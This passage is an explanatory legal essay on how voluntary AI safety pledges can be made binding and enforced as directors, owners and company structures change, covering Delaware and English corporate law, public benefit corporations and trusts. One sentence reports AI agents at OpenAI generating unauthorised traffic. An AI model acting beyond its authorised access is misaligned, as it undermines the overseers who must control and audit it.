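# Who holds and enforces voluntary corporate safety commitments over time

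## What does it mean to hold and to enforce a voluntary safety commitment?

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safe conduct that no law required the organisation to make. Among companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known examples are the joint pledges made at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the safety frameworks in which individual developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company may make such a promise sincerely, but whether anyone can force the company to keep it years later is a separate, legal question.

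A company can act carefully without committing to do so in the future. Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) that in November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Those pauses were voluntary, and without a further promise the companies remained free to choose differently with the next model.

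### Promises that nobody can claim

Courts enforce only some promises. In *An Introduction to Consideration*, Snyder and Burge start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, which defines a contract as a promise "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy". They concede that this is somewhat circular, since the law enforces contracts and a contract is whatever the law enforces. The definition still distinguishes contracts from promises that the law does not enforce.

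What usually puts a promise inside the subset is consideration: something of value that the other side gives, or promises, in exchange. Gamage and Kedem (2006), in *Commodification and Contract Formation*, complain that the traditional doctrine lacks a sound theoretical justification; American and English courts apply it all the same. The casebook chapter *The Basic Requirement of Consideration* quotes the House of Lords in *Rann v. Hughes* (1778), that no action can arise from a "naked promise", and illustrates the rule with a necktie. Someone who promises a tie as a gift may change his mind up to the moment he hands it over. His sincerity makes no difference, and neither would a large audience. (There are exceptions. English law enforces a promise in a deed, a document with special formalities, even if nobody gave anything for it, and American courts sometimes protect a person who reasonably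 relied on a promise.)

A pledge to "the public" is not normally enforceable as a contract, because the public gave nothing in return. Loose wording often weakens it further. In the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, the signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement certain controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies argues that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The White House added dates in December, but the companies still said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met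 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

There are four usual ways to turn a promise into an obligation:

- Two parties can make an agreement in which each gives something, and then either can sue the other.
- Somebody can place property in trust, so that trustees must use it for the stated beneficiaries or purpose.
- A company can write the promise into its founding document. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, that is the certificate of incorporation, which ranks above the bylaws and any policy.
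- A legislature can impose the duty by statute, whether or not the company ever promised anything. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes a California act, effective since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

A pledge can also have legal consequences without being binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, may act against companies that deceive the public, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warns that a company could face such action if it publicly promises one thing and does another. In negligence cases, courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A practice that began as a pledge and became common can therefore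 count against a developer that neglected it, as Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. A court does not order the company to keep its pledge in either case, since the FTC acts against the deception and a negligence suit compensates the injured person.

### Five questions, and a company in 2032

In a hypothetical case, the five founders of an AI company pledge in 2027 that the company will not train a model past a stated capability threshold without an outside audit. By 2032 all five have left, and the company wants to skip the audit.

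The pledge has a common form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for protocols that trigger a specific response when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. What the facts leave open is where the founders put it. They might have published a blog post, signed a contract with an auditor, amended the company's certificate of incorporation, or signed a statement in their own five names, and the legal position in 2032 differs in each case. Five questions bring out the differences:

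1. Whom does the commitment bind: the individuals who spoke, the company, the members of a group, or whoever comes after them?
2. Who is the holder, meaning the person or body with a legal right or power to insist that the commitment be kept? Some commitments have none.
3. Who is the enforcer, meaning the person or body that can bring proceedings or use a legal power after a breach?
4. Who has the power to amend, meaning to change or end the commitment lawfully, and whose votes or consents does that take? This includes any override, a power of shareholders or others to end a protective arrangement without the consent of those who run it.
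5. What happens when the people change?

The holder of a commitment is often also its enforcer. An auditor whose contract entitles it to inspect each large model, for example, can both insist on the inspection and sue if the company refuses. The two roles are separate when the FTC pursues a company for deceiving the public. The agency is then an enforcer of sorts, but there may be no one, including the agency, who had a right to the promised conduct.

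Wildeford recounts that Google announced in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it removed the commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. If the pledge bound anyone, it bound Google, but no outsider appears to have had a legal right to demand that Google keep it, and Google could amend it alone. The employees whose protest led to the pledge had no vote on its removal, and the company had meanwhile dismissed staff who protested against a later contract with Israel.

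Someone with the power to enforce a commitment may not use it. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2024) observes that only state attorneys general can typically enforce the duties of a US nonprofit's directors, and that they are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. He therefore asks who has the power, reasons and incentives to enforce a company's social purpose. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a practical test for any authority to halt an AI system, which requires a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. Without such a stop, the paper treats the authority as unproven.

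### Four ways the people can change

"The people change" covers four different events.

If directors or staff leave, the company remains the same company and keeps its contracts, but it loses the people who remember why the pledge existed and would have objected to dropping it. As far as the facts show, such departures are the only change at the company in 2032.

When a company's shares change hands, the company continues, but the new owners gain the votes attached to those shares, usually including the vote on who sits on the board. A pledge that depended on sympathetic directors can then fail at the next board election without anyone having broken it.

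Another firm may merge with the company or buy it. A buyer of the whole company takes on its obligations, but one who takes only the models, computers and staff may leave them with the seller. A pledge not to train models without an audit then has little effect, because the seller no longer trains any. Sellers sometimes bargain over safety commitments as part of the sale. Tallarita notes that DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work.

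When a company joins or leaves a group of signatories, the bargain changes for the others, even if they have not changed themselves. A developer that accepted a burdensome limit on the understanding that its rivals would do the same may want to be released from it if one of them leaves. Companies that join later may also face different terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that seven companies made the 2023 White House pledges in July and eight more joined in September, when the White House also redefined which models the pledges covered.

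### The legal terms

Legal personality is a company's status as a person in law, separate from the people who own and run it. A company that signs a ten-year lease owes rent in the tenth year, even if every director who approved the lease has left. The separation also means that a promise founders make in their own names is not automatically the company's promise.

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's complaint. In the US federal courts, the claimant must have suffered an injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a favourable decision would probably redress it; EPIC's *Article III Standing* sets out the last two requirements. The Supreme Court made "injury in fact" central in 1970, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Justia's *Substantial Interest* explains that a concrete injury is enough however many people suffer it, but an abstract injury shared by all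 citizens is not. A citizen worried that a developer has skipped an audit would therefore probably lack standing, but a hospital whose records the developer's model had destroyed would probably have it. State courts and the English courts apply their own tests. The federal rule fits safety pledges badly because the pledges exist to prevent harms that have not happened yet and would threaten nearly everyone.

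Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a purpose. A director breaches it if she steers the company's audit contract to a firm that she secretly owns. The textbook from CCCOnline explains that shareholders own a corporation while its directors and officers manage it. The duty exists to keep those managers honest. They owe it to the corporation and its shareholders in an ordinary Delaware corporation, and to the company in an English one, but in neither case to the public.

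A remedy is what a court or other authority can do about a breach, and four kinds matter here.

| Remedy | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Makes the wrongdoer pay for a loss | A developer compensates a customer who paid for an audited model and received an unaudited one |
| Injunction | Orders someone to act or to stop | A court forbids a training run until the auditor has finished |
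| Removal from office | Takes the decision away from the person who misused it | A court replaces a trustee who ignores the purpose of the trust |
| Penalty | Punishes, usually with a fine to the state | The US communications regulator fined a consultant $6 million over robocalls with a cloned voice of President Biden |

Damages are a poor remedy for breaking a safety pledge. If the company skips its audit in 2032 and nothing goes wrong, nobody can show a loss, and if the result is a catastrophe, compensation may be of little use. An injunction would make the company carry out the audit, but only if someone with standing reaches a court before the training run ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

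### Courts, reputations and what outsiders can see

Anyone can criticize a company for breaking a pledge, and journalists, customers, employees and legislators can all damage its reputation by doing so. Wildeford thinks companies take this risk seriously, but that the pressure works only while governments and the public are watching, and that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment for any reason with minimal immediate repercussions. Reputational pressure can discourage a breach, but it gives nobody the power to forbid one. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that an outsider who disagrees with most AI laboratories today can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose that laboratories start by publishing who holds which power, and that contracts and then laws give outsiders the power to stop a laboratory's actions.

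Anyone who sues or publicly criticizes a company over a safety commitment needs facts, and the company has most of them. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against 30 indicators drawn from the 2023 White House pledges. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence from the company. Companies have sound reasons to keep quiet about security, so a zero doesn't show whether a company broke its promise or kept it without disclosing the details. Tallarita observed that when Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for straying from its mission, he had to rely on the little public information there was and guess at the rest.

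An outside audit checks whether a company has kept its other promises, and it also produces information that the company itself may lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A company that quietly skips an outside audit therefore also prevents anyone from getting evidence they might have acted on.

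### Firm pledges and flexible ones

A disagreement about how firm a pledge should be underlies the legal questions. One side holds that a pledge which is easy to change commits nobody to much. An article in Just Security on US policy argues that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Competition makes this worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would do better if all were careful, yet each gains by cutting corners. On this view, companies abandon a flexible pledge once keeping it puts them at a disadvantage, even though the pledge was meant to hold them in that situation.

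Others argue that a pledge nobody can change may bind people to a mistake. A threshold set in 2027 might measure the wrong thing by 2032, or a better safeguard might have replaced the promised audit. Wildeford cites as a warning an American statute that Congress meant to protect the environment, but whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have stalled clean-energy projects. Tallarita distrusts corporate self-regulation but thinks a contractual "straitjacket" is unworkable, because no contract can specify in advance whom to hire as chief executive or how to balance safety against business in a particular case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a related worry that commitments by AI systems themselves could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations. A company bound by a pledge it cannot change could face the same problem.

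The managers of 2032 may be right that the audit is obsolete, but they also save time and money if it disappears, so their word is weak evidence. Much then depends on who must agree to a change and whether any of them would lose by agreeing. Tallarita's ideal is an instrument that keeps a safety commitment credible and enforceable even if the original decision-makers leave or change their minds. He calls designing one a very difficult challenge, "perhaps insoluble even".

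## Does a company's pledge outlast the directors and owners who made it?

A company's obligations survive every change of directors, managers and shareholders, but the next board can drop any policy that never became an obligation.

A Delaware company's permanence comes from section 122 of the state's General Corporation Law, which gives a corporation "perpetual succession" unless its certificate of incorporation limits its life. The section also lets the corporation make contracts and go to court in its own name. In England, the House of Lords reached the same result in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon had sold his bootmaking business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the court held that the debts belonged to the company and not to him.

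### Why the next board has so much freedom

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a board of directors in charge of the corporation's business, except where the corporation law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In the running example, the directors of 2032 therefore have the same authority as those of 2027 and can reverse their decisions. In *Quickturn* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a rule that a board had adopted while facing a hostile bid. The rule would have barred newly elected directors for six months from dismantling a takeover defence. The court rejected it because any newly elected board has full power to manage the corporation.

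Courts also rarely second-guess the new directors' decisions. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, describes how judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, which lawyers call the business judgment rule. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 141*, part of an open law casebook, traces the presumption behind the rule to section 141(a).

Suppose the directors in 2032 read a staff memo saying that the audit takes four months and finds little, and they vote to abandon it. A stockholder who sues would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The judge would not consider whether the audit was a good idea. The rule equally protects directors who keep an expensive audit when stockholders would rather have the money. But directors have no discretion to break the law or violate the company's certificate, so it matters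 a great deal whether the founders wrote their promise into the certificate.

### The ladder of corporate instruments

A Delaware corporation can adopt a safety commitment at any of six internal levels. Broadly, the higher the level, the more people must agree to remove the commitment.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | The executives | None |
| Management policy | The executives, or the board over their heads | None, unless the policy sets a procedure |
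| Board resolution | The board | Majority of the directors present |
| Bylaw | The stockholders, and usually the board too | Normally a majority of the votes at a meeting |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders together | Board resolution, then a majority of all voting shares |
| Certificate term with a class vote or special share | The board, the stockholders and the protected class | As above, plus the consent of the class |

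A company can abandon a press statement without formally repealing it, by taking the page down or no longer acting on it. A management policy has more force inside the company because employees have to follow it. Some policies set out how they can be amended, such as through review by a safety committee, but if that procedure is itself only a policy, the executives can change it first.

A board can repeal a commitment it made by resolution. Under section 141(b), a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, unless the certificate or bylaws require more. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore meet and three of them can repeal the commitment. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a safety committee, but it can later take them back.

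Bylaws are the corporation's internal rules, mostly about meetings, offices and elections. Section 109 lets stockholders amend them and allows the certificate to give directors the same power, which most certificates do. The board can therefore often remove a safety bylaw as easily as a resolution. The bylaw may also be invalid, because section 141(a) allows the certificate to make exceptions to the board's authority to manage the company but does not mention bylaws. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have made directors reimburse certain election expenses even when their fiduciary duties required them to refuse. The court said bylaws should govern procedure, not particular business decisions. On that reasoning, a bylaw requiring two-thirds of the directors to approve any large training run looks valid, but it is doubtful that a bylaw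 could forbid the run.

#### The certificate

To amend the certificate under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. Because the majority is of all those shares, not just the votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, according to the casebook on H2O, so neither the board nor the stockholders can amend the certificate without the other's consent.

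If the board won't propose the amendment, though, holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors without giving a reason under Section 141(k) and elect new ones who will. A staggered board slows this down. Its directors are divided into up to three groups, one of which stands for election each year, and stockholders can remove them only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. With three equal groups, a hostile buyer needs two annual elections to win a majority of the seats.

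Putting a promise in the certificate may also give someone the right to enforce it. Under section 124, a stockholder can ask a court to stop a corporation from acting beyond its powers, and the attorney general can ask the court to forbid unauthorised business. If the certificate denied the company the power to train a large model without an audit, the owner of a single share could probably seek an injunction against the training run. The section gives members of the public no such right.

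#### Class votes and special shares

Section 242(b)(2) gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their class. This protection is narrow. Fox and Snap amended their certificates to shield senior officers from some damages claims without a vote by the Class A stockholders. Some of those stockholders sued in 2022 to have the amendments declared invalid, according to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because the right to sue an officer belonged to stockholders generally and was not peculiar to their class.

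By the same logic, a clause that only requires an audit before each large training run gives no class of shareholders a special right, so the company can delete it without a class vote. Founders who want to require a class vote have to state in the certificate that the clause cannot change without the consent of a named class.

That class may consist of a single share with little or no economic value, held by someone the founders trust. Section 141(d) also allows the certificate to let a class elect its own directors, who may have more than one vote each, and then only that class can remove them without cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both use share classes to give bodies other than their investors a say in who sits on the board.

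The certificate can also require more than a simple majority. Under section 242(b)(4), a clause that requires 80% of the shares to approve a change can be repealed only with the approval of 80% of the shares. Without that rule, a bare majority could remove the 80% requirement first and then the audit.

### The vote of 2032

Suppose the company in the running example has 1,000 voting shares in 2032. Outside investors hold 620, employees hold 300, and the five founders kept 80 when they left. The directors and all the investors want to skip the audit, while the employees and founders want to keep it.

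If the commitment is in a blog post, the chief executive can cancel the audit without a shareholder vote, so the holders of the 380 opposing shares have no say.

If the pledge is an ordinary term of the certificate of incorporation, the board proposes to delete it and needs 501 of the 1,000 votes. The investors hold 620, so they can outvote the founders and employees. The company has to file the amendment with the state, so outsiders can discover it. If the founders had required a two-thirds majority, the company would need 667 votes, and the investors would be 47 short. They could make up the difference by buying shares from employees.

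If the term can change only with the consent of a special share's holder, and that holder is an independent nonprofit, the investors could buy every other share and still be unable to change the term. But the nonprofit can consent at any time. It might do so because its board has changed since 2027 or because it relies on the company for money.

### Contracts that tie the board's hands

Directors and stockholders cannot cancel a contract by vote. The company can still break it, but the other party can then sue for damages or an injunction. In Delaware, a contract is a problem if the board uses it to sign away its judgment, because later directors then cannot do the job that section 141(a) gives them.

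Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, one day before its shares began trading in 2014. The agreement required the board to get his written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. It also required the board to have no more than eleven seats, recommend his candidates for a majority of them, and give those candidates a proportionate share of places on every committee. A pension fund that owned shares sued over the agreement.

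In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, rejected the company's comparison of the agreement to commercial contracts. The company had argued that every contract limits a board. An exclusive supply contract, for example, prevents the directors from choosing another supplier, and a loan agreement may forbid them to pay a dividend. Laster drew on *Quickturn* and on a 1956 test of whether a restriction removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. Commercial contracts normally pass this test, but this agreement accompanied no commercial deal, mostly bound the board rather than the company, and gave the board no way to end it.

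Laster held that the eighteen consent rights, taken together, left a board that "is not really a board". He also struck down the committee rule and the duties to recommend the founder's candidates, fill vacancies with them and cap the number of seats. The founder could still name candidates, and the company could still promise to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. Laster added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted by putting it in the certificate.

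On this reasoning, an AI developer that hires an auditor for five years to inspect its large models has made a commercial contract that binds the next board. Giving a safety organisation a permanent veto over everything the board does would look much more like the Moelis agreement.

#### The legislature's answer

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) in 2024, which allows a corporation to make contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The corporation can promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent. A term is unenforceable if it contradicts the certificate of incorporation or would be unlawful if included in one.

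The section sets no minimum shareholding and lets the board decide the minimum the company must receive in return. A safety organisation that bought one share could therefore apparently bargain for a veto over unaudited training runs, and sue if the company ignored it. The section doesn't cover an organisation with no shares, which has to rely on the older case law.

Investors with other aims can obtain the same power. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) points out that Delaware amended its statute in March 2025 to define a controlling shareholder by the power to elect a majority of the board, although section 122(18) lets a shareholder take over managerial authority by contract. Controlling shareholders owe fiduciary duties in Delaware, but an investor who obtained a contractual veto over safety spending might direct that part of the business without owing them.

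#### The later fate of the Moelis case

The new section exempted pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal went ahead. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster without deciding whether he had read section 141(a) correctly. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the outcome depended on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act never has legal effect and cannot be repaired, while a voidable act stands unless someone successfully challenges it in time. The court held that the agreement's terms were at most voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its certificate. The pension fund had waited nine years, six years past the comparable limitation period, so it lost. Jenkins (2026), in *Stockholders Agreements*, found it a little disappointing that the court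 did not address the merits.

The court did not rule on the merits, but its ruling on delay may matter more for a safety contract. The figures in the case imply a limitation period of three years. If a company publishes a doubtful agreement in 2027 and no stockholder challenges it before 2032, a suit claiming it violates section 141(a) would probably also fail because of delay.

In June 2026, Laster (2026) approved a settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. The dispute concerned an agreement that let the founders of an insurance business and their fellow owners keep a veto over mergers, senior appointments and changes to the certificate for as long as they held 10% of the shares. The settlement narrowed the veto and added a "fiduciary-out", which lets the board act without consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. The founders can contest that determination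 in court. A fiduciary-out in a safety contract would give the directors of 2032 an argument for skipping the audit, but they would have to defend it before a judge under a stricter test than the business judgment rule.

The opinion also bears on certificates. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), Laster read the Supreme Court as implicitly rejecting the idea that the board has some core power that even the certificate cannot alter. He thought it also rejected a milder version, under which the certificate can give such power to someone else only if the recipient takes on the directors' fiduciary duties. If he is right, founders could use the certificate to hand decisions about dangerous models to an outside body. But this is one trial judge's reading, and he expected the effects on section 141(a) disputes to be hard to predict.

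### Public benefit corporations

The certificate can also change what directors have to consider. Delaware has allowed companies to organise as public benefit corporations (PBCs) since August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate names one or more specific public benefits, such as the safe development of AI. Under sections 362 and 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must manage it in a way that balances three things:

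- the financial interests of the stockholders
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the certificate

The statute does not rank the three or require any particular result. A PBC's purpose of developing AI safely does not commit it to an audit, and its board may conclude in good faith that the money would do more for safety elsewhere. Drafters can be more specific. OpenAI's told directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

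Section 365(b) makes the directors' balancing decisions very hard to challenge. A director satisfies her fiduciary duties if her decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make her interested, so a director whose stock would gain $50 million from an early release can vote to skip the audit and still count as disinterested. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. Since Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, a successful plaintiff might win a court order but no money from the directors.

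Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If an unaudited model endangers a city, its residents cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, even though they are part of the public that is supposed to benefit. They may have other claims once they are harmed, but they would have those against any company.

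The PBC form does allow directors to spend stockholders' money on safety, and they can defend the spending by citing the statute that requires them to weigh safety. This helps a board that wants to keep its pledge but does little to make an unwilling board keep it.

#### Reports and lawsuits

A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Section 366 requires the report to give the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore judges the company by standards it chose itself, and the company has to share the report only with its stockholders. The certificate or bylaws can also require the company to report annually, publish the report, or obtain certification from a third party.

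Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% of the outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million.

If an unlisted PBC is worth $1 trillion and all its shares have the same value, the plaintiffs need stock worth $20 billion. Hardly anyone but a large investor or a founder could bring such a suit, although employees might pool their shares. If the same company were listed on an exchange, the threshold would be $2 million, or 0.0002% of the company, which is one ten-thousandth of the unlisted threshold. The two thresholds are equal for a company worth $100 million.

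The casebook on H2O notes that ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The threshold applies only to suits over the directors' balancing duty, so a stockholder who claimed that the company had broken an express audit clause in its certificate would apparently not need 2%. Founders of a PBC therefore have good reason to write out an audit clause rather than rely on the general duty.

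#### Leaving the form

A PBC can give up that status. Until 2020, it needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to delete the public benefit from its certificate or to merge into an ordinary company. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the votes required for such changes. The legislature removed those rules in 2020, and the general rule of section 242 now applies, which requires only a board resolution and a simple majority.

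In the company with 1,000 voting shares, investors with 620 could not have met the old threshold but can meet the new one. The change also made it easier to become a PBC. That was one reason for it, because fewer founders will choose a form they cannot leave. A company that wants the old protection can put a two-thirds requirement in its certificate, which section 242(b)(4) then protects.

### Mergers and asset sales

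When two Delaware corporations merge, the "debts, liabilities and duties" of each attach to the surviving company as if it had incurred them itself (section 259, reproduced in Justia's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger*, 2025). An auditor with a contract can therefore enforce it against a buyer that had no dealings with the founders. A policy is not a debt, liability or duty, so it does not pass to the surviving company in this way.

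In a merger, a term in a company's certificate is less secure than a contract, because the certificate disappears if the company does. Even a class vote may not protect the term, because the Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on certificate amendments does not automatically extend to a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders did get a vote, because the certificate protected them against adverse changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If a special share's terms lack similar wording, a well-advised buyer could use a merger to remove its protections without a class vote.

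Buyers often keep the company they acquire as a subsidiary. Its contracts and certificate of incorporation stay in force, but the buyer becomes its only ordinary stockholder, chooses its board and can amend any term of the certificate that an independent class of stockholders has no power to protect.

In an asset sale, the company sells its models, computers and other property but continues to exist. If it sells substantially everything, section 271 requires a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares. American courts generally hold the buyer only to obligations it agreed to take on. They make exceptions where the sale is in effect a merger, where the buyer merely continues the seller's business under a new name, or where the parties used the sale to defraud creditors. A genuine sale to an independent rival fits none of these exceptions.

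The founders of 2027 could prepare for this by having the auditor's contract require the company to sell its models only to a buyer who accepts the same audit. If the company broke that term, the auditor could sue it for damages but might have no claim against the buyer. The certificate could instead require the consent of the special share's holder before any sale of model weights, so the holder could block the deal.

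### How English law differs

An English company's articles of association cover much of what a Delaware company puts in its certificate and bylaws. Under section 21 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can amend the articles by special resolution, which requires 75% of the votes cast, and the directors have no veto. If everyone voted, investors with 620 of 1,000 shares could not remove an audit clause from the articles, but in Delaware they could remove one with the board's help.

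Section 22 allows a company to entrench a provision by setting stricter conditions for changing it, such as the consent of a particular shareholder. But the shareholders can always override the entrenchment if they all agree. A guardian of the pledge therefore needs its own share so that it can block unanimous agreement.

English law gives a company less freedom than section 122(18) does to contract away its own powers. In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992) the House of Lords held that a company could not validly promise to give up its statutory power to increase its share capital. Shareholders could agree among themselves how they would vote on an increase, but the agreement bound only those who had signed it, so a later buyer of shares would not be bound without signing too.

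Section 172 requires a director to act in the way she believes, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. She must consider the long term, the community, the environment and the company's reputation, but she doesn't have to give them the same weight as profit. If the company's articles set a different purpose, that purpose can replace shareholder benefit as the aim she must pursue.

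A shareholder with any number of shares can sue on the company's behalf if the court gives permission. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission in 2023 to challenge the directors' climate strategy. The High Court refused, largely because it left it to the directors to weigh competing considerations.

England also has a legal form for businesses that serve the public, the community interest company. A public regulator can in some circumstances appoint or remove such a company's directors and sue in its name. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute creates no such regulator.

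## Can a trust hold a safety commitment?

A nonprofit that holds a special share may stop using it to enforce the commitment after the nonprofit's board changes. Founders can reduce this risk by putting the share in trust. A trustee must use trust property for the purposes stated in the trust document, and a court can compel or replace a trustee who does not. But a trust must hold property, and a pledge alone does not count as property.

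### Property, trustee and purpose

The person who creates a trust, called the settlor, usually transfers property to a trustee and says whom or what it is for. The trustee becomes the property's legal owner. If it is a share, her name goes on the company's register and she casts the vote, but she may not treat the share as her own. If a grandmother leaves $100,000 in trust for her grandson's schooling and the trustee spends it on a car, the grandson, who is the beneficiary, can ask a court to make the trustee repay it. A purpose trust serves an aim, such as maintaining a grave or keeping a newspaper independent, instead of a beneficiary.

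A trust must hold property, and founders who promise an outside audit in a blog post create none, so a trustee would have nothing to vote, spend or sue on. Shares, money and rights under an enforceable contract are all property. If the company agrees with a trustee, in return for payment, to admit an auditor before each large training run, the trustee owns that right and can hold it for a purpose. Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries* suggests that courts had long used trust theory to uphold the rights of outsiders who stood to benefit from a contract, before contract law recognised those rights directly.

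### How a trust outlives its trustees

Unlike a company, an ordinary trust is not a legal person. It continues because its property passes from one trustee to the next with the same obligations attached. When one of several trustees dies, the survivors normally own all the trust property. If no trustee remains, a court can appoint one, under the old rule that a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee. The Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter opens with provisions on the court's power to make such appointments and the new trustee's title to the property.

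A new trustee has much less freedom than a new director, because she holds the share on the original terms even if she disagrees with them. When a trustee is replaced in England, the deed appointing the new one transfers most trust property automatically, but company shares need a separate transfer. If the trustees neglect it, the company may go on treating a retired trustee as the shareholder.

A trust document can let the serving trustees choose their successors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This prevents investors from filling the trust with their own candidates. But a small group that keeps recruiting similar people may gradually lose sight of the trust's purpose, and there is no election to correct this.

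An outside appointer, such as the head of a scientific academy, can bring in people whom the serving trustees would have passed over, but may also lose interest. Delaware addressed this problem in July 2026. As Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) explains, someone who fails to fill a required vacancy within 60 days of being notified now counts as having declined, and the trust's beneficiaries can then fill it by unanimous consent. A purpose trust may have no beneficiaries, so its founders should name a second appointer in the trust document.

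A court is independent of the company and the trustees, but it is slow, and the judge may know little about AI. Under English law, if the document names no appointer and every trustee has died, the executors of the last trustee to die can choose the replacements, so a family solicitor acting as executor could decide who holds a veto over dangerous training runs.

### Why somebody has to be able to enforce it

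English courts settled the central rule in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804, affirmed in 1805). Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved. Her relatives challenged the gift. Sir William Grant held that benevolence was wider than charity, so the gift had to meet the test for private trusts: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Nobody fit that description, so the bishop could have done as he liked with the money, and Grant thought that would make him its owner, not its trustee. Under this rule, which lawyers call the beneficiary principle, a trust that nobody can enforce is void unless it is charitable.

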